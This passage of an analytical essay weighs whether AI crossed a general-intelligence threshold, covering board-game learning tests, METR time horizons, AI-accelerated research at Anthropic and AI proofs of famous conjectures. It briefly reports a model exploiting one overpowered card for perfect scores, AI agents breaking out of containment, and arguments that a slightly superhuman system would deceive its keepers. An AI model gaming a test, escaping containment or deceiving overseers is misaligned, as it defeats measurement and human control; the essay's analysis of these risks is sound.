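The scores are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a November 2026 paper, also took its figures from the original table. More recent evidence about memory comes from a board game.

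### Learning from practice

In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether three leading models get better at an unfamiliar task with practice. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based wilderness exploration game. They had the rulebook and could take notes between games. Their scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 games, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an experienced player achieved.

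The models failed in two ways that practice should have corrected. Players lose cards through "fatigue", and a day in the game ends when their cards run out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and random play loses 3.5, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. The models also tried few starting decks, although the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. When Epoch AI gave them an expert's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

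Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's score after eight practice games with its score without practice. At the end of July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. An outside audit had found that the setup probably held the models back, and Epoch AI agrees that the test doesn't measure the most they could learn.

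A high score doesn't always show broad learning. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wanted to test whether models learn to play well overall, not whether they can find a single trick.

Memory also depends on the software around a model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out how to play unfamiliar games. Simon Willison noted in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on it with the standard software, but 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. So an apparent gap in a model's abilities can close without any change to its weights.

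### One number or several

Krakauer proposes describing AI models along several dimensions instead of by their general intelligence. Part of the argument is that models increasingly use tools such as search engines and code interpreters, and a test that forbids these is like testing literate people without letting them write. Dhar and colleagues found other evidence that a single ranking leaves things out, since models' results on the ARC-AGI puzzles were a poor guide to how much people liked the models' answers.

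Deciding which dimensions to use is difficult because they depend heavily on the tests. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) describes 5,055 models with three factors, including one for common sense and one for resisting popular misconceptions, but the researchers chose the number of factors. In *BenchMIRT*, Wiggers describes an analysis of 100 models on 16 reasoning and safety benchmarks, in which the two main dimensions were reasoning and safety. Different benchmarks might have produced different main dimensions.

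The case for a single number is that it summarizes most of the differences on existing tests. In all seven analyses that Krakauer checked against randomly shuffled scores, the first component, but not the second, was stronger than chance could easily explain. Ilić and Gignac argue that a reliable general factor justifies giving each model an overall score, which makes it easier to compare many models or follow progress over time. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) suggest preferring whichever description of models' abilities best predicts how they will do on tasks they have not yet attempted.

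Scoring each ability separately is safer than relying on a single total when judging what a new model might suddenly be able to do. Suppose a model scores 9 out of 10 on nine abilities and 0 on a tenth, long-term memory, for a total of 81. If its developers raise its memory score to 9, the total rises to 90, which looks like ordinary progress. But a month-long job that depends on remembering the first week would go from impossible to feasible. Filling one gap would cause this jump in capability, without any new mechanism for general intelligence.

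## Has overall progress at the frontier ever jumped?

A new model can gain one ability abruptly while overall AI progress stays steady. But if general intelligence makes a system different in kind, gaining it should eventually show up in measures of overall ability. Researchers now have several years of these measures for frontier models, the most capable of their time. The clearest jump came in late 2024, when companies began to train models to reason in writing. There is also evidence, which some dispute, that progress sped up again in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up AI research.

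### How big is a big jump?

AI Impacts studied 38 historical trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives, and found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once, measured at the trend's earlier rate. The first atomic bombs, for instance, brought several thousand years' worth of progress in energy per pound of explosive. Jumps of more than a century happened on average about once per thousand years in each trend. The rate across trends in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

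A fast-moving field can rarely produce a jump of this kind. If the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump would move it from tasks that take an expert one hour to tasks that take about 70 working years. Even a jump of one or two years is a major event in AI.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

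$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time the task takes a person and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time. If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 1, the system should succeed on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people.

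METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the frontier time horizon at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released a revised version with more tasks. According to the LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, the revision lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. At that rate, horizons were growing about sevenfold a year. The seven-month figure is longer mainly because it includes the slower years before 2023.

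Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. AI companies had greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and Greenblatt had thought this might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025.

The next big gain was harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, that gain would have taken five months. But Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers everything from no gain to nearly 16 months of progress at that rate.

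The interval is so wide because the tests were too easy. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that few such tasks were left. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading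 philosophical arguments. So the steady trend in time horizons mostly describes work that a computer can check.

### Could the method hide a jump?

The critique *How to game the METR plot* argues that the logistic curve makes a smooth exponential trend almost inevitable. Its author could reproduce the trend from each model's overall accuracy, without knowing which tasks it solved. The post also points out that frontier models' time horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours.

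A METR researcher replied in the comments that other curves, even ones that fit badly, give the same exponential trend. The researcher attributed this to the tasks being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and models' overall scores rising at a roughly constant rate. Another commenter estimated the horizons without assuming any particular curve and found a similar trend, with more uncertainty.

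The reply is convincing about the curve, but it also shows that how large a jump looks depends on the scale. One commenter noted that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 66, 70 and 75 percent on METR's tasks, which looks like modest progress, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly three times o3's. A very large jump, such as a model suddenly solving most of the tasks its predecessors failed, would be obvious on either scale. Small jumps are harder to judge, because with 14 tasks in the range that matters, one or two lucky successes can noticeably raise a model's horizon.

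The scale used to measure progress can also create apparent jumps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. For AI systems, tasks that take a person two minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A system whose ability grew at a constant rate would pass through the first range quickly and appear to jump.

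The long-term trend is more reliable than any single horizon. METR's original analysis treats the times people took on its tasks as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in those times. A systematic error could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how fast they grow. The check could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

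### Reasoning models

Epoch AI tracks a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Since then the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way, according to Epoch AI. These are some of the leading models up to mid-2026, with a calculation of how long each gain would have taken at 6 points a year:

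| Model | Released | ECI | Gain over the row above | Months since the row above | Months at 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 3.8 | 15 | 8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 3 | 13 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 3 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 7.3 | 8 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 5.1 | 4 | 10 |
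| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 6.6 | 4 | 13 |

In the second half of 2024, the frontier advanced as much as it would have in about two years at the old rate. The exact size of this jump is uncertain because the 90 percent confidence interval for o1-mini's score extends down to 133. At that score, its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet would equal only six months of progress at the old rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change more formally. It used four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted the later data. On the first three, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models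 and one for other models, predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, although Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted the data well, so progress may have sped up gradually rather than at a sharp break. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024.

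If we take the two lines at face value, reasoning models brought a jump in both capability and growth rate. It is less clear whether their mechanism changed as sharply. They are still transformers, and older models could already write out their working when asked. The biggest change was in training, which taught models to use that working far better. Epoch AI notes that companies also began to use more computation for each answer at about the same time, so it is hard to say which change mattered more.

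This is the best historical evidence for the threshold view, because a few related changes improved scores on many benchmarks. But the gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. If the new training had activated a general mechanism, scores on WeirdML should have risen faster too, and METR should not have found models so much weaker at tasks that call for judgment.

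### Temporary or permanent?

A faster trend may also turn out to be a single jump spread over a few years. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argues that companies could increase reinforcement learning very quickly because it began as a small share of their computing budgets. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the budget. The post estimated that horizons were doubling every three and a half months and predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace would make horizons about ten times as long as two years at the slower one, a difference of roughly two years of progress at the slower pace.

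No such slowdown had appeared in the ECI by mid-2026. Instead, some people saw another jump when Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos model that spring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the scores of Anthropic's public models could fit a single step up at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. If Mythos was simply a much bigger model, that step would be a jump in capability from scale alone. But Mowshowitz argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single step, because they show progress continuing to accelerate.

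### AI that speeds up AI research

Those scores come from an investigation by METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period already includes the first reasoning models, so this would be a further acceleration.

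The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The public can't check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

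Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In an August document, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic called a speed-up above two plausible, although it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low.

Doubling the rate of progress would require a much larger boost to researchers, as Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.) Progress comes from more computing power and better software. Suppose each contributes one unit a year. To raise the total from two units to four without faster growth in computing power, software has to contribute three units, so it must improve three times as fast. If software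 had instead contributed two units out of three, doubling the total would require it to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of each, so making software improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Since ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, Cotra guesses that the boost to labor is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold. But Cotra's calculation starts from METR's estimate, and it would give a much smaller figure if the true acceleration were a factor of 1.4.

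Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

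A month later, however, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements could be true if AI is doing a large share of the work but each improvement is also becoming harder to find, so that progress continues at its usual pace. The situation may also have changed, or the claim in the interview may have been worded less carefully than the one in the report.

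Other evidence from inside companies suggests that benchmark trends overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's horizon with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because real work is messier than METR's tasks, and a constant gap would not change the growth rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October.

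METR's finding and Google DeepMind's can both be right. METR's estimate applies to one company and to well-specified tasks, and the true figure could be as low as 1.3. Anthropic may have automated more of its research, or its earlier scores may have been too low, which METR suggests as one reason for the smaller estimate of 1.4. A modest speed-up at Anthropic, with a smaller one or none at Google DeepMind, would fit the public evidence. Outsiders can't rule out a larger speed-up, because METR considered the redacted evidence more informative than what it could publish.

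The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" on November 10, 2026. All the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress by a substantial amount. Before that, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main reason for the new forecast was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab, so the forecast is not independent evidence of a speed-up.

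Their forecast depends on whether the speed-up will cause further speed-ups. If progress stays at twice the old rate, the next two years will bring four years' worth. If the rate instead doubles again after every two years' worth of progress, the first two years' worth will take 12 months, the next six months, then three, and so on. Total progress would then grow without limit as the end of the second year approached. Physical limits would prevent that, but the two cases are identical for the first 12 months, so a doubled rate of progress is consistent with either. Neither case requires any model to differ in kind from the one before it.

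## Do AI discoveries in mathematics show that a threshold has been crossed?

In 2023, Ruthenis predicted in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that an AI research assistant would either lack general intelligence and contribute nothing new, or have it and threaten humanity's existence, with "nothing in-between". In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If Ruthenis was right, those systems are generally intelligent and extremely dangerous. If they aren't generally intelligent, a great deal of original research doesn't require general intelligence.

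Ruthenis mainly had research on AI safety in mind, but he applied the same reasoning to mathematics. He thought nobody could build an AI that is superhuman at mathematics and harmless everywhere else. Different fields of mathematics study objects that behave very differently, so he argued that a system able to invent a new field would have the mechanism for understanding anything, including how to deceive people. A system without that mechanism would be "not much use". Proving a famous conjecture is a smaller achievement than inventing a field, but it is clearly a new result, so the prediction covers it.

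### What AI proved in 2026

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, trace the main results from May to November, and Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, adds ten from August. With two other November results, the list looks like this:

| Month | Results |
|---|---|
| May | Disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years |
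| August | Ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science |
| September | The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow |
| October | Solutions or progress on 372 problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture |
| November | The Riemann hypothesis, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, and VP ≠ VNP |

The October results came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted on a single day. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later, and all three shared a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts"). An unreleased model wrote the manuscripts after attempting about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, October 2026, "New Math from OpenAI").

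Some of the answers surprised experts. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a solution to a problem about building quantum operations that Aaronson and a colleague posed in 2007. The answer was the opposite of what most researchers expected. Another paper gives a faster way to multiply matrices, using a completely different approach from the one that set the previous record.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to dismiss as routine. A unique game is a puzzle with many unknowns, each taking a value from a fixed list. Every rule links two unknowns, and the value of either one determines the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy, because a solver can try each value for one unknown and follow the rules from there. Subhash Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes intractable once a few rules have to fail. If the list of values is long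 enough, it is NP-hard even to tell a puzzle in which 99 percent of the rules can hold from one in which only 1 percent can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The result implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, unless P = NP.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, texted her husband, Aaronson, that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a redundant way of writing data, and the test checks a few symbols to see whether the whole is close to a valid message. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and thought a proof using a more natural code might exist.

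The Riemann hypothesis states that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. The farther these zeros could be from that line, the farther the number of primes up to *n* could be from a simple estimate. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that by October, AI had proved that none of these zeros is more than 3/8 from the line. There are about 5 × 10<sup>77</sup> primes up to 10<sup>80</sup>. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the October result limits the error in the estimate to about 10<sup>70</sup>, and the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10<sup>40</sup>.

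Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the full hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they confirmed the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly the standard statement, and several independent programs checked the reasoning.

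### Crossed, but still weak?

The evidence fits badly with one possible defence of the threshold view, that these systems have become generally intelligent but are still weak. Ruthenis allows for a stage at which the general mechanism exists, but he describes its contribution at that stage as "a rounding error". He also expected that a system able to make very significant discoveries would already be capable of causing human extinction. By his standards, anyone who credits the general mechanism with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should conclude that the system is no longer weak.

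It is difficult to test whether such a system threatens humanity's existence, because it could be a threat for years before it did any harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that our being alive should not reassure us much. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, counts AI agents breaking out of containment among the old predictions that have come true. But an agent can escape from a badly secured computer without understanding everything, so such escapes are weak evidence that the systems have Ruthenis's general mechanism.

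The general intelligence behind the Riemann proof may also have been Alpöge's. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that AGI would not have needed him. Alpöge describes a more even partnership. He chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler problem, and steered Claude to a setting where they might work. He writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

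His main example concerns Sergei Stepanov's proof of a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. The proof relies on repeated roots. A polynomial such as (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup> has a repeated root at 1, which can be detected because its derivative, 2(*x* − 1), is also zero there. Whole numbers can't be differentiated this way. The new proof imitates repeated roots with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed that for primes up to *X*, the chain should have √*X* links, so primes up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

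Marcus is right that the proof doesn't show what Claude could do alone. His objection is much weaker against the October results, because a single prompt leaves little room for expert guidance. People chose the problems and checked some of the answers, but human mathematicians had that kind of help from other people long before AI.

### New ideas or new combinations?

Ruthenis's essay suggests another explanation, that the proofs only recombine existing ideas, as he thought the language models of 2023 did. The Riemann proof partly fits this account. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The Unique Games proof fits less well, given Moshkovitz's reaction to its central construction.

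Without a measure of novelty, however, almost any discovery could count as recombination. Human mathematicians also build on what they know. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by proving much of a conjecture that others had made decades earlier about a link between two kinds of mathematical object. Chollet's generalization difficulty, which depends partly on the length of the solution, could in principle measure novelty, but nobody can calculate it for the Riemann proof. The proof's current length of 17 million lines is a poor guide because Alpöge expects other people to simplify it greatly.

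The same difficulty affects the experiment Ruthenis discussed, in which a model trained on everything people knew up to one date tries to make later discoveries. Suppose one of those discoveries combines an insight from physics with a fact from advanced biology. A biologist who didn't know the physics would have to work it out from first principles, but the model has already read both and only needs to connect them, so its success would prove little. A longer gap between the training cutoff and the discoveries would make this shortcut less likely to work, but Ruthenis thinks that only a dangerously capable system could then pass, and he doubts that anyone could identify a gap that avoids both problems.

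The proofs of 2026 are an informal version of this experiment, in which the later date is when people would have found each proof without AI. People would probably have found some of them soon. Aaronson writes that many colleagues had been closing in on one October result, a proof that a class of shallow quantum circuits cannot compute parity. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish their own milestone as rumors of the AI proof spread.

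The Riemann hypothesis seemed much further away. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035, according to Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, and those forecasts presumably allowed for help from AI. But on the day of the announcement, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a different proof, written without AI, also became public. Masullo had planned to spend about another year polishing it, according to Huxiu's *黎曼猜想被证明之后* (2026), and readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. People may have been only a year or two from proving the hypothesis unaided if someone can repair the draft, or decades away if nobody can. So even with a finished proof, we can't say how large a gap Claude crossed.

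### Theorems and concepts

A better test of invention may be whether AI produces concepts that mathematicians adopt. For example, if two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes can't cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer can prove this by trying every arrangement. A much shorter proof uses the colors of the squares. Each domino covers one black square and one white square, but the missing corners are the same color. Only this second proof contains an idea that people can use on other boards.

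Mathematicians often value such ideas above the theorems themselves. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls that one of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the preliminaries right. He also quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who thought that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

The 2026 proofs have so far done poorly on this measure. In October Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of OpenAI's proofs. Alpöge released only computer code because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Claude's first theorem in the written version began by explaining that a number other than one half must be either greater or less than one half. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share and learn from, which the AI proofs are not. That may be a good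 definition of a proof, but it is a weaker argument about what the AI can do, because a mathematician's important idea would still be original if it were written in illegible handwriting.

There are early signs that others will use ideas from these proofs. Within two days of Alpöge's announcement, someone named Rubinstein had used AI to write a 164-page explanation of the proof, organized around one key inequality and two estimates. Huxiu also reports that a footnote by Alpöge led GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to work out a short proof of a famous theorem by Pierre Deligne, though nobody had yet checked it. Alpöge credits OpenAI with including in its results an argument that he immediately recognized as a simpler form of Stepanov's. If OpenAI's model found that argument, an idea from one AI proof has already helped produce another.

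It is too soon to expect much more. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will probably take years to extract the ideas from the Riemann proof, though they are clearly interested. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theater on December 1 to hear about it. Even widespread adoption would not establish a threshold, because concepts range in importance from those that help with a single proof to those that start a new field, and there is no obvious point in this range at which a system becomes generally intelligent.

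### Uneven progress

People who think the threshold is low, or that there isn't one, can explain the results more simply: models became steadily better at mathematics until they could solve problems that everyone else had failed to solve. They would expect intermediate steps like the October result on the zeros of Riemann's function. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day, with bounds of different strength. That would be a strange coincidence if success depended on something only one company had discovered. The timing is weaker evidence if OpenAI already had its proof and published it in response.

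OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9 percent of the problems it attempted in October, which also fits a gradual improvement, since those problems might have happened to suit it. Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different because it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that people can test conclusively, including research on AI itself.

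This is a good reason to expect rapid progress well beyond mathematics, but general intelligence as Deutsch and Ruthenis understand it would also have to work on problems that have no reliable test. The models of 2026 are much weaker on such problems, as METR found when it asked them to design new evaluations. In the summer of 2026, some of the strongest publicly available models also learned little or nothing from repeated practice at an obscure board game.

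Progress is uneven even within mathematics. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> − 2. One solution is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The line that just touches the curve at that point meets it again at *x* = 1.29, *y* = 0.383, which is another solution in fractions. Repeating such steps gives infinitely many solutions from the first. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to produce all its infinite families of solutions. This curve has rank 1.

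Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that mathematicians had searched for years for curves of high rank when Claude beat their record in days. A month later, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on Mathstodon. *Transformation*, a Quanta Magazine column on mathematics and AI, treated this race as evidence of AI's current limits. AI-assisted searches had raised the record from 29 to 32, but they used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, and it is still unknown whether ranks can grow without bound.

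The race shows that AI can improve a record quickly without contributing a new idea about the underlying question, but not that the question is beyond AI. The column appeared on November 19, and Alpöge announced the Riemann proof the next day.

### Who chooses the problem?

Deutsch has a different standard for general intelligence, which none of these results meets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a test to him in which a future model, GPT-8, solves quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory, and can explain why it chose the problem and how it found the solution. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He said we know people are general intelligences from their stories, because human thinking is "primarily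 about choosing motivations" and not about turning prompts into output.

Nobody has yet run Altman's test in full. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a candidate framework for quantum gravity, but not a solution, among November's AI results. It also notes that people still set the agenda. In mathematics, OpenAI chose which problems to give its model, and Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude compiled a timeline of how they found the proof, but Alpöge warned that his account might make no sense where he had to rely on Claude's summary of the technical parts.

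A system's ability to explain a discovery is useful evidence that it didn't make the discovery only by luck. Whether the system chose the problem is less useful as evidence, because many doctoral students work on problems their supervisors picked, and nobody doubts their general intelligence. Choice also comes in degrees. Claude chose how to pursue a goal that Alpöge had set, and a system could choose somewhat larger goals without choosing all of them.

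Developers also train models to do what people ask, so a model's failure to choose its own projects may reflect its training more than its abilities. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) urges mathematicians to decide what they want mathematics to become instead of waiting to see what AI does to it. If people keep that decision for themselves, AI may never get the chance to pass Deutsch's test, however capable it becomes.

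## Would there be warning signs?

An AI system capable of great harm might arrive after years of visible warnings, or after none that anyone recognized. The three views of general intelligence predict that an observer would see different things beforehand:

| View | Test scores | Internal structure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Skills improve, but no score separates a weak general intelligence from a strong system without one. Later, scores rise steeply in unrelated fields together | A general mechanism forms while scores still look normal | Harm from systems below the threshold, which is a poor guide to what comes after it |
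| Low threshold | A steady rise, with no break at the human level | The same basic mechanism throughout, with more memory, better methods and more knowledge | More frequent and more serious as systems get stronger |
| Continuum | A separate curve for each ability, with some far ahead of others | Many parts that change at different times | Small versions of most kinds of harm before large ones |

The last two rows differ little in practice, because on both views experience with today's systems helps developers prepare for the next ones. The first reply below *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that if the threshold is low, today's systems have already passed it, so developers can still learn by trial and error even if lessons from systems below the threshold are worthless above it.

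### Why a weak general intelligence might go unnoticed

Ruthenis thinks behavior can settle whether a system is generally intelligent only at the extremes, when it produces gibberish or when it has outwitted its keepers and taken over the world. Language models fall somewhere between. If a model plays a tester's newly invented game well, that may be because the game resembles two games it can already play and a blend of their strategies works. Inventing a new field of science on request would be convincing, but Ruthenis thinks only a strongly superintelligent system could do that, and by then it would be too late to test it.

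Safety researchers could also draw the wrong conclusions from a weak general intelligence. While the general mechanism has almost no effect on behavior, safety techniques that ignore it will seem to work, and techniques that target it will seem like wasted effort. Developers would therefore keep the wrong techniques until the mechanism became dominant.

This is dangerous only if testers miss the mechanism while it is weak and it becomes strong before they get another chance to detect it. In the comments, a critic asked why developers could not add computing power and privileges very slowly, and recognize general intelligence when the system became slightly better than people. Ruthenis accepted that this could work in principle, but he thought even a system as able as a human genius would be too dangerous to experiment on, and that a slightly superhuman one would be very good at deception.

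The critic also asked how Ruthenis knew that people are generally intelligent. Ruthenis relied mostly on introspection and on the argument that people can model anything, but the critic thought the fact that people do science was better evidence. Doing science is outward behavior, so a similar test should be possible for machines.

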